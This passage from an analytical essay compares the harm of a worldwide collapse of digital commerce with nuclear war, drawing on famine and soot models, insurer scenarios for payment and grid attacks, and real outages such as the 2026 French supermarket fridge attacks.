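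Jehn describes an economic model by Hochman and colleagues in which trade instead stays open after an India–Pakistan war. The world's food calories fall by 10 to 12%. Prices jump, then come down quickly as farmers switch from livestock and vegetables to staple crops. However, the model leaves out the bombs' destruction, so India's farming and trade continue as if the country had not been attacked.

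Sharing could matter even more. Xia and colleagues found that there would be enough food to keep everyone alive after even the largest India–Pakistan war if countries divided all food equally, people ate all the grain now fed to animals, and no household wasted food. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore depends as much on political choices as on climate.

After the US–Russia war, the study's global totals imply food for about 2.3 billion people, even if everyone shared equally, ate half the grain meant for animals and wasted nothing at home. Feeding the other 4.4 billion would require other sources for about two-thirds of the world's minimum food needs. Some of that food could come from hardier crops or from farmland in warmer places. Researchers have also proposed resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from wood and protein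 from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Xia and colleagues left all of these sources out of their totals, and they think some could save many lives if the factories to produce them were already running. But building and supplying those factories would take electricity, steel and transport, which the war would have disrupted.

The crop estimates are uncertain too. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that nobody has calibrated the crop models for light as dim as in a nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, are growing plants under those conditions to find out how the plants respond.

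The famine model omits several factors that would raise the death toll: shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination of farmland, and the increase in ultraviolet light as hot soot destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after the smallest India–Pakistan war. This direct harm to people is tiny compared with famine, but the effect of ultraviolet light on crops is still unknown.

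### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree most about whether the smoke would rise high enough to cool the planet for years. In 2007, Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues argued in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities could have this effect. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. They simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could wash it out.

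Reisner's team also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed in the upper atmosphere, as the other group had done, and got similar cooling. So the two groups roughly agree on what soot does there, but disagree about how a bombed city burns.

Hess lays out Robock's three main objections. First, Reisner simulated a suburb of Atlanta with less than 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, but a firestorm needs about 4 grams. (In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single rising column that sucks in air from all sides.) Second, the simulated air was dry, although water vapour releases heat as it condenses and pushes smoke higher. Third, Reisner simulated only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

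Reisner replied with new simulations. Raising the fuel to 4 grams roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased it only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. He argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which burns badly and collapses into rubble that smothers flames. He also thought he had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 because he had assumed that all the fuel turned into soot. Moisture can form clouds that lift smoke, but those clouds can also rain it out.

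Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got both results. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) found that rain removed the soot quickly if the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. With 16 grams and 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

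Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university researchers tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects the laboratories' interests have shaped their work. That is a reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't tell us how concrete burns, and the Livermore team did find cooling in simulations with enough fuel. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Hiroshima had a firestorm, while the fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

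The National Academies committee reviewed the dispute without choosing a side. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death tolls. The committee concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027.

If Reisner is right, most of the predicted climate famine after a small regional war would not happen, and the toll would be closer to the 27 million direct deaths than to 255 million. The toll of a US–Russia war depends less on whether Reisner is right. Even if nine-tenths of its soot never reached the stratosphere, 15 million tonnes would remain, about as much as in the scenario that left 926 million people without food. The bombs would kill 360 million people even if there were no soot.

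### Whether nuclear war includes the other catastrophe

A large nuclear war would also destroy much of digital commerce. According to *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), the largest clusters of data centres are in Virginia, Beijing and London. All three are in countries attacked in Xia's US–Russia scenario. Many of the main stock exchanges and central banks are in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Cloud backups would help only while there was electricity and a working network, and the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions could damage both.

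*Global industrial disruption following nuclear war* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger) estimates that a US–Russia war would destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but could cut industrial output by 25%, because surviving factories would lose their suppliers. The 25% figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from past disasters, from hurricanes to the Second World War.

If a large nuclear war caused a collapse of digital commerce and also burned hundreds of cities, it would be worse than the collapse alone. This is true however many people a collapse would kill, because if failed payments and deliveries turned out to be deadlier than expected, the war's toll would rise too. The two tolls can't simply be added together, though, because some of the people killed in the blasts would otherwise have died from the collapse, for example from a lack of insulin.

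The argument is weak on how many countries a war would disrupt. An attack on widely used software could stop tills in Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa on the same day as in the United States, while a war in the northern hemisphere might leave payment systems working in some of those countries. Stoutland and colleagues found little modelling of what would happen to countries that nobody attacks, and they note that digital systems now have more backups in more places. But they also cite a 2024 study of New Zealand, which found that losing trade, finance, energy and digital systems would severely test even a remote country. A large war would therefore probably cause most of the same disruption, but no simulation has shown that it would cause all of it.

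Cold War research shows how much recovery from a nuclear war can depend on commerce. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum calculated that American output could return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. Most optimistic studies assumed that property rights, laws and markets would still work. A 1982 Cato Institute report, which considered lost bank records and unpaid wages, gave 40 or 50 years as a more reasonable estimate, if recovery was possible at all.

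A 1987 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives the most support to fears of economic collapse. It found that an attack on American energy supplies, with less than 1% of the country's own nuclear arsenal, could disrupt the economy so badly that most Americans would starve. In this model, an economic breakdown can kill far more people than the explosions that start it. But the model simulated a fuel shortage, which is a loss of infrastructure, so it can't show that people would starve if refineries and power stations kept working and only the payment and ordering systems failed.

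The inclusion argument fails for a single bomb. Jaworek and Williams imagine a nuclear strike on Chicago that closes its main airport, cuts freight routes across North America and causes trillions of dollars in direct losses, but shoppers in Paris or Nairobi could probably still pay by card or phone. A months-long collapse of digital commerce across many countries would be broader and could be worse. The $11.5 trillion loss in the earlier worked example was equivalent to between 115,000 and 11.5 million deaths, while one 100-kiloton bomb might kill or injure 300,000 people. Counting the bomb's economic damage as well would make the collapse less likely to be the worse of the two.

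A small war between India and Pakistan is harder to compare with a collapse of digital commerce. It would wreck digital commerce in two countries with about a fifth of the world's people, and banks and retailers elsewhere would lose the Indian firms that run some of their software. The National Academies committee thought that even a limited exchange might disrupt trade and finance more widely. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, goes further, warning that water and power systems could collapse far from the explosions. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither source simulates payments or deliveries failing worldwide for months. The war would still be worse than the worked example, because its 27 million direct deaths exceed even the highest estimate from converting the example's lost output into deaths. A collapse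 of digital commerce would match the war only if shortages killed tens of millions of people.

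## What simulations of payment, power and industrial failure predict

No one seems to have simulated digital commerce failing across many countries for months while the power stays on. Researchers have modelled a less severe event, an attack on one payments system, and more severe ones, in which a region or the whole world loses electricity. Their estimates range from a loss smaller than that of a bad recession to harvest failures like those after a nuclear war.

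### A payments attack that costs $3.5 trillion

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which hackers attack a major payments system and disrupt businesses around the world. They estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

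Lloyd's *Research methodology* starts with a forecast of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. It then applies the shock and measures how far output falls short of the forecast over five years, at each of three levels of severity.

| Severity | Loss over five years | Probability | Lloyd's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
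| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

(The announcement doesn't give the middle loss, but the other figures imply it.) The $3.5 trillion is an average of the three losses, weighted by probability:

(2.2 × 3.32 + 9.1 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.12) ÷ 3.94 = 3.5

The mildest attack has 84% of the weight in the headline figure, so that figure mostly reflects losses near the bottom of the range. The estimate for the worst case is $16 trillion.

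Lloyd's presents its probabilities as the chances of an attack within five years, but they may be annual. An event that happens once in 30 years has a 3.3% chance of happening each year and about a 16% chance over five years. The methodology page also calls the expected loss, which is $140 billion here, the "average annual loss". If the percentages are annual, the chance of one of these attacks within five years is about 18% rather than 4%. The estimates date from 2023, before AI systems became so good at finding flaws in software.

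A five-year loss counts the effects of a payment outage over five years, even though payments resume long before then. For example, a shop that loses a month's sales may cancel its plans for a second branch, and the builders who would have worked on it then have less to spend.

Spread over five years, a loss of $3.5 trillion is about 0.5% of world output, and a loss of $16 trillion is about 2.5%. If the whole $16 trillion fell in the first year, it would be about 14% of that year's output, a severe slump. The five-year total is the same whether the loss is spread out or falls in the first year, and it doesn't measure how many people would go without something essential in the first month.

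Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre have used the same approach for other disasters. Their pandemic scenario costs $13.6 trillion, as Wells (2024) reported for Reinsurance News, or nearly four times as much as the payments attack. Their solar storm scenario costs $2.4 trillion, according to Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. That is less than the payments attack, even though a solar storm can knock out power grids. Each figure averages over its own mix of mild and severe cases, so the comparison can't show that losing payments is worse than losing power.

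The model measures harm only as lost GDP. At $3.9 million per life, the world value in the earlier worked example, a loss of $3.5 trillion is equivalent to about 900,000 deaths, and the extreme attack's $16 trillion to about 4.1 million. At $1 million per life, the lowest value in that example, the extreme attack is equivalent to 16 million deaths, still fewer than the 27 million people the bombs would kill directly in the smallest India–Pakistan war. So if the harm stays economic, even the worst payments attack that Lloyd's modelled would be less bad than a small nuclear war.

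### A blackout across fifteen American states

Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre had already modelled a deeper failure in *Business Blackout* (2015). In this scenario, hackers hide malicious software in the control rooms of American power stations for months. In July they use it to wreck 50 large generators, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. The 50 are only about 7% of the region's large generators, but operators keep undamaged ones off until they understand what happened. About half the area has power again within three days, while parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

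The researchers ran three versions:

| Time until 90% of the region has power | Generators damaged | Direct lost sales | Five-year loss to the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 3 weeks | 50 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 4 weeks | 100 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

They assumed that people without power would spend half as much as usual and that workers would produce half as much. In the mildest version, 29.5% of Americans lose power for the equivalent of 3.78 days, which cuts the country's consumption over three months by 0.61% (0.295 × 3.78 ÷ 91 × 0.5). They then fed this shock into an economic model, along with a drop in exports and a 5% fall in confidence. For the longest blackout, they used a 20% fall.

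The five-year loss is about 4 to 4.6 times the direct lost sales, depending on the version. The two amounts measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that most of the damage comes after power is restored, as firms move away and foreign investors choose other countries. That also makes the totals less certain, because they depend partly on how large a loss of confidence the researchers assumed. In all three versions, the economy returns to normal before the end of the third year.

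The report's section on health and safety describes deaths but doesn't estimate their number. In its scenario, heat kills people in nursing homes, backup generators fail in hospitals, and drivers crash at dead traffic lights. A chemical leak into the water supply sends 10,000 people for treatment. Insurers commissioned the work to learn what claims they might face, which probably explains why it is much more precise about money than about deaths. Deaths measured in real blackouts are a better guide to how many people would die.

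The scenario also shows how a power cut disables shops. People rush to buy supplies on the first day, then card payments fail and few people can get cash. The researchers didn't test whether a loss of payments could cause a blackout.

### Harvests without fuel, fertiliser or electricity

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen to crops if electricity grids failed worldwide. It lists four possible causes: solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks on grids, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stay at home.

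Researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 kilometres across and compared yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They used a statistical model to estimate how much yields depended on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then used the model to calculate yields with those inputs reduced or removed.

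The world's stored diesel would run farm machinery for about the first year, but its spare nitrogen fertiliser would cover only about an eighth of normal use. The researchers assumed a similar shortage of pesticides. Electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. From the second year there would be no fuel, pesticides or artificial fertiliser, so farmers would rely on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

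| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. The regions that farm most intensively lose the most. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. In parts of Central Europe the loss reaches 75%. Africa loses about 26% in both periods, since many of its farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery, but many African countries are still at risk because they import grain from the regions that lose the most.

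The general pattern in these estimates seems believable, but the percentages are rough. They come from comparing farms that use many inputs with farms that use few, and nobody has observed a modern farm losing all its inputs at once. A farmer in Iowa who suddenly had no fertiliser would also have no oxen, no experience working with them, and seed bred for fertilised fields. Moersdorf and colleagues left these problems out for lack of data, and they think the true losses would be larger. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a 60% fall. The model also has at least one implausible result: rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

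Even a 60% fall is much smaller than the roughly 90% loss in the worst years after a US–Russia war. A better match is an India–Pakistan war that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and leaves 2.1 billion people without food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) compared that war with infrastructure loss and found that the typical country's wheat yield fell by a similar amount in both.

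Jehn and colleagues modelled food trade by cutting each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. In their model, most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their food imports after infrastructure loss and 50 to 100% after nuclear war. The war would reduce imports more because the cold would be worst in big northern exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia, leaving Australia as the last major wheat exporter.

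However, Jehn and colleagues modelled both cases with ships and lorries still running. Infrastructure loss would stop most of them once the fuel ran out, which the researchers say could make it the worse disaster. They also left out export bans, which would probably make both disasters worse. The results for the war depend on disputed soot estimates, so if less smoke reaches the stratosphere than they assumed, infrastructure loss could be worse for harvests than the war.

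Recovery would probably be easier after infrastructure loss than after nuclear war, because fields would still be warm enough for crops and yields could rise as power and fertiliser returned. After the war, the cold would last for years. Infrastructure repairs could still be slow, because large transformers, which grids can't run without, normally take 12 to 24 months to make, and the factories that make them need electricity.

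### Whether people could eat without industry

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues argue in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* that farming could feed everyone even if yields fell to the pre-industrial level of about 1.3 dry tonnes of food per hectare.

By this estimate, the harvest could barely feed everyone. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, which would yield roughly 2 billion tonnes. At 4,000 calories per kilogram, that is about 2,600 calories a day for each of 8.2 billion people. A person needs around 2,100, so about a fifth of the harvest would be left for seed, spoilage and working animals. People would have to eat almost all the grain that now feeds livestock, and farmers would have to grow food on land now used for cotton, tobacco or biofuel.

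Denkenberger and colleagues suggest ways to widen that margin. Farmers could plant more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and more potatoes and yams, which give many calories per hectare. They could fertilise fields with ash from wood in landfills. To clear new land without power tools, they could cut a ring of bark from each tree, leave the trees to dry out and then burn them. Sailing ships and animal-drawn carts could move the food. People could learn that a plan existed from shortwave radios that don't depend on the grid.

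Time is the greatest difficulty. The world's food reserves last 4 to 7 months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, and people can't train oxen or convert ships in a week. Many of the methods are untested, and Denkenberger and colleagues guess that only thousands of people know about them. They argue for funding such preparation, and all four are associated with research on the loss of industry. Their paper is good evidence that most people could survive infrastructure loss if governments prepared, but much weaker evidence that most would survive it today.

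### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known prediction about losing the power grid is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. People usually cite it when discussing an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can overload electrical equipment.

The 90 percent figure comes from a novel, *One Second After* by William Forstchen. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book at a congressional hearing on 10 July 2008, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). *First Truths* (2016), by the missile defence campaign group High Frontier, quotes his summary of the plot: a weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska, and a year later "90 percent of our population is dead". William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study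 EMP attacks, replied that this was in the correct range. He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

His commission's 2008 report was vaguer. A passage in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* warns that "many people may ultimately die" if power stays off for a long time, but gives no percentage. The 90% figure gained authority as witnesses repeated it. Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, cited the commission's report in testimony and said there were two estimates, two-thirds dead and 90% dead, a difference of about 80 million people. According to Futurism's *Congressional Report*, Graham and a colleague told Congress in 2017 that an attack could kill "up to 90 percent of all Americans". Townhall (2025) still repeated the figure, crediting it to "people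 much smarter than I".

A novelist can guess right, so we should test the number even though Lifehacker Australia dismisses the claim because it came from fiction.

Graham's argument about a rural economy is weak, because American land can clearly feed more than 30 million people without electricity. In 1900 the United States had about 76 million people, more than a fifth of today's population, and still exported grain, though horses pulled the ploughs and almost no farm had electricity. But the country did have railways, coal and millions of working horses, which Americans today would struggle to replace in a year.

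The country would also not run out of calories in the first year. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) studies the opposite disaster, in which every crop dies but industry keeps working. Even in September, when stocks are lowest, stored American crops could feed the whole population for 21 to 22 months. This assumes that people eat the maize and soybeans meant for animals and fuel, waste little and accept a ration of 2,100 calories a day. After an EMP attack, farms would still produce new harvests, though smaller ones.

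So for 90% of Americans to starve within a year, the food would have to exist but not reach them. That could happen to many people, since much of the grain sits in Midwestern silos far from the big cities, and Richards assumed working lorries and mills. The lorries might still run after an electromagnetic pulse. According to Lifehacker Australia, the EMP commission exposed 55 vehicles to simulated pulses, and only six, at the highest levels, needed restarting. But the lorries would still need fuel from pumps that run on electricity.

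Dirty water, missing medicines and violence would add to the deaths, but nobody in this chain of testimony calculated how many. The best modelling support for a majority dying is still the 1987 MIT study of an attack on American energy supplies. Tens of millions of deaths seem quite possible if the whole grid stayed down for a year. There is no good basis for the 90% figure, and it doesn't apply to an attack that stops payments but leaves the grid working.

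### From failed payments to failed power stations

Whether a collapse of digital commerce could be as bad as nuclear war depends on whether it would also lead to infrastructure loss. If electricity, fuel and farming continue, the closest model is the Lloyd's payments scenario, a slump with losses in the trillions of dollars. If they fail worldwide, the closest is Moersdorf's, a famine with harvests down by a third to a half.

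If a gas-fired power station's payment system failed, the gas company could keep supplying it and record what it owed, and a government could guarantee the debt. If the software that schedules pipeline deliveries failed too, operators could arrange them by phone, as long as the phones worked. The station would shut down only if these fallbacks also failed, it ran out of spare parts, or too many workers stayed home because they couldn't buy food or petrol. To bring down the grid, many other stations would also have to fail at about the same time, before engineers got the commercial systems working again. These would have to include some that don't need regular fuel deliveries. Dams and wind farms need no fuel, and a nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 months or more before refuelling.

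Each of these failures is possible, and a six-month collapse would give them much more time to happen than a three-week one. But electricity companies and governments would also have six months to find workarounds, and they would have every reason to put power stations first.

Farming could suffer even if the power stayed on. If ordering failed in the weeks before planting, seed and fertiliser might sit in warehouses until it was too late to use them. Moersdorf's first-year losses of 15 to 37% give a rough sense of scale, since farmers in that year of the model have diesel but little fertiliser or pesticide. Missing one season of orders should do less harm, because irrigation pumps would still have power and factories could still make fertiliser. It could do more harm if farmers also couldn't get seed or diesel, and the model doesn't cover a seed shortage.

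None of these models shows a failure of commerce causing infrastructure to fail. The payments scenario measures lost GDP, *Business Blackout* starts with wrecked generators, and Moersdorf and colleagues start with the grid already down. Jehn and colleagues took their crop losses from Moersdorf's results, so they also assume the grid is down. Denkenberger and colleagues come closest. They observe that grids increasingly rely on the internet for monitoring and communication, and conclude that losing the internet "could have similar implications" to an attack on the grid. That worry is reasonable, but it is an inference about the networks that digital commerce runs on, and it doesn't apply if only payment and ordering software fails.

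An attacker could skip the whole chain by striking the grid directly, as the hackers do in *Business Blackout*. The hackers there get into more than 100 sites, but protective equipment makes the attack unworkable at 57% of them, and most of the region has power again within weeks. To cause infrastructure loss on the scale that Moersdorf modelled, attackers would have to do far more damage, on many grids at once, and keep engineers from repairing it.

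## What outages and attacks have done to shops, payments and suppliers

Simulations leave out most details of how people respond when the software stops, such as whether a manager can still find the warehouse's phone number. We can learn some of these details from real outages. All of them were far smaller than a collapse of digital commerce across many countries, but several lasted for weeks, and one recent attack destroyed food directly.

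### Fridges heated to 50°C

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took control of the refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets and other food businesses and used it to heat the food. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and staff had to throw away fresh and frozen goods, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so more than nine in ten still had working fridges.

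Freezers collect ice, so the small computers that control them regularly run a warm defrost cycle. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), a security company's analysis, describes an unauthorized eight-hour defrost at a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux. The attackers probably needed no malicious software, because defrosting is an ordinary command.

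Shops connect these refrigeration controllers to the internet partly because European rules require timed temperature records and an alarm (Poireault, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*). The connection also lets engineers fix faults without driving to the shop. Many of the controllers came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which said that two of the models were obsolete and that owners had not updated a third model (Poireault, 2026, *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*). The attackers also hit devices sold by the American company Copeland. A scan in August had found 3,726 Danfoss controllers that anyone could reach online. DomainTools Investigations blames default passwords and settings, and calls the attack method "trivial".

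A year before the attack, Danfoss had told customers that it was ending all support for several old products already in shops. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* that the company's reason was a new European cybersecurity law, meant to make devices safer, which would have required it to keep issuing security updates if it continued support.

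On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The evidence included text in Farsi and tools that investigators linked to the unit, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed the supermarket attacks, though a Danish government agency thought it was too early to judge whether they had played any part (B.T., 2026, *Pro-russiske hackere tager skylden for cyberangreb mod kølesystemer*). DomainTools Investigations notes that the groups' video contained only details that were already public, and that nobody outside the French government has verified France's evidence. The French account seems stronger because it comes from an investigation by several agencies, but it covers only the October attack.

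The October reports did not confirm any role for AI. A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation, but a simple script can do that. Amir Preminger of the security firm Claroty told Poireault that the attack wasn't sophisticated, although somebody had clearly steered it towards causing damage. In early November the Belgian cybersecurity agency still didn't know whether the attackers had used AI. The attack is good evidence of how much harm badly protected equipment allows, but not of what AI adds.

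Estimates of the losses are incomplete. Two shops in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost €270,000 of goods between them. B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) counted 300 affected Intermarché and Netto shops. At the Haguenau rate, they would have lost about €40 million, which fits Intermarché's figure of "tens of millions of euros" in a day. All 700 affected businesses would have lost about €95 million, or less than €1.50 for each person in France. The true value of the spoiled food is probably lower, because some of the businesses were small butchers and because reporters tend to find the worst-hit shops first. The €95 million does not include damage from the fires the attack caused, of which there were at least 15.

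Three weeks later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* that fridges had also heated up in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and elsewhere. The list of affected countries eventually grew to at least 11. Danfoss said the models were the same as in France, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss involveret i cyberangreb* (2026). Euronews reported in *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) that hackers had probed the systems weeks beforehand. So many owners had left the controllers exposed even after three weeks of headlines. One Belgian installer began calling out technicians at 1 a.m. and found that the broken units needed physical changes as well as new software.

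Attackers also tried to heat cold stores at three sites of the French national blood service, but separate temperature monitoring saved the blood. Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026) describes Claroty's earlier finding that a hacked controller could switch off the cooling while still displaying normal temperatures, which is why separate monitoring matters.

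Repairs can take much longer than the attack. At an Israeli food factory, hackers wiped office computers and sabotaged the freezers, which broke the compressors and spoiled food. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) reports that the company stopped work for over a week while it waited for parts from abroad. If hundreds of factories had needed the same parts, some would have waited much longer.

### Thirteen cases side by side

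The table lists the French attack with twelve other failures. Most of the costs are the affected firm's own losses, but three are calculated differently. The Jaguar Land Rover figure, from Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, covers the whole British economy. The CrowdStrike figure is the insurer Parametrix's estimate for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The Amazon figure is the top of a range of insured losses from the risk modeller CyberCube.

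| Case | What failed | Sites or users | How long | Fallback | Cost | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French fridges, 2026 | Refrigeration controllers | About 700 food businesses | Six hours of heat, then days of gaps in stock | Other shops | Tens of millions of euros at Intermarché | None reported |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Online orders, some stock systems | One British chain | 46 days without online orders | Paper; shops stayed open | About £300 million of profit, before insurance | None reported |
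| Co-op, 2025 | Stock ordering | About 2,300 British food shops | Weeks | Remote shops got deliveries first | £206 million of sales | None reported |
| UNFI, 2025 | Wholesale ordering and invoicing | Supplier to over 30,000 North American locations | About three weeks | Manual orders; rival wholesalers | $350–400 million of sales | None reported |
| Coop Sweden, 2021 | Tills | About 800 food shops | Up to most of a week | A phone payment app in some shops | No public total | None reported |
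| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Factory, parts and dealer systems | About 5,000 British organisations | Five weeks without production | Early payments and a state loan guarantee | £1.9 billion | None reported |
| Maersk, 2017 | Bookings and office computers | 17 of 76 port terminals | Ten days to rebuild | Paper and personal phones | $250–300 million | None reported |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office systems; the firm then stopped the pipeline | 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days | Stored fuel and road tankers | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered | None reported |
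| Rogers, 2022 | Phones, internet, debit payments | Over 12 million Canadian customers | About a day | Cash and rival networks | C$150 million in refunds | None confirmed |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Medical claims and payments | Most American hospitals | Weeks, and months for some services | Rival processors, paper, loans | $3.1 billion | None confirmed |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Blood-test laboratories | Hospitals and surgeries in south-east London | Months | Paper results; other laboratories | About £33 million | One, with delay a contributing factor |
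| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows computers | 8.5 million machines | Hours to more than a week | Manual check-in and paper | $5.4 billion | None confirmed |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Databases and the services that use them | Thousands of firms | About 15 hours | Mostly waiting | Up to $581 million | None reported |

### How long stocks last

Criminals hacked Marks & Spencer and Co-op within days of each other in spring 2025. Marks & Spencer kept its shops open but ran parts of its food business by hand, which left gaps on shelves and increased waste. Its food sales still grew over the half-year, but its clothing sales fell sharply because its website had closed. The rival chain Next said a competitor's trouble had helped its own sales.

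Co-op's food shops had more difficulty because the company shut down some of its own systems to keep the attackers from locking them, which left shops without their usual way of reordering. The warehouses still had food, but working out by hand what to send to each of the 2,300 shops was slow. Co-op sent deliveries first to remote places, including Scottish islands, where customers had few other grocers. In most towns, shoppers who found half-empty shelves could walk to a competitor.

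UNFI, the main supplier to the American chain Whole Foods, had the same problem at the wholesale stage. It took its network offline in June 2025, and some of its customers ran short of goods within days even though its warehouses still held stock.

American food and drink shops hold roughly three weeks' sales in stock, according to US Census Bureau figures. But that average includes wine and tinned tomatoes, which can sit for months, while stocks of milk, bread and salad may last only a day or two. Stock also runs out faster when worried customers buy more than usual, or when a shop takes on the customers of a closed neighbour. If sales double, three weeks' stock lasts about ten days.

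Managers keep stocks low because storage costs money and fresh food goes off. Ordering software made that safe by letting shops restock the next day what they had sold. Without the software, a shop would need either larger stocks or staff who can predict demand well enough to order by phone.

A shop with full shelves may still be unable to sell. In July 2021 criminals attacked Kaseya, an American firm whose software other companies use to manage their clients' computers. The tills at Coop Sweden failed as a result, and the chain closed most of its 800 shops. Customers couldn't pay in cash either, because the tills themselves didn't work. In the French attack, larger stocks would have made things worse, because the extra frozen fish would also have been thrown away. Extra tinned and dried food would protect against both kinds of attack, provided shops were willing to sell it using a notebook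 and a calculator.

### Suppliers that nobody could replace

Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage did the most harm to firms that were not themselves attacked. The carmaker shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025, and its factories made no cars for about five weeks. Car factories take deliveries of parts shortly before they need them, so the suppliers had nowhere to send what they had made. Many depended on Jaguar Land Rover for most of their income and still owed wages and rent. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company pay its suppliers.

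In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread worldwide within hours. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) measured the effect on customers by comparing companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims with similar companies that didn't. As the damage spread to customers, the initial fall in profits grew about fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Firms survived by spending their reserves and borrowing, mainly from banks.

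Change Healthcare, which passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, had few easy substitutes either. In February 2024, attackers used a stolen password to get in through a login page that didn't require a second proof of identity. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals a few weeks later, 94% reported financial harm, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, lent providers about $9 billion to keep them operating.

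A telecoms fault can also stop payments through a hidden dependence. When the Canadian network Rogers failed for about a day in July 2022, debit payments stopped across the country, even for customers of other phone companies, because the debit network Interac relied on Rogers. Interac later added another supplier.

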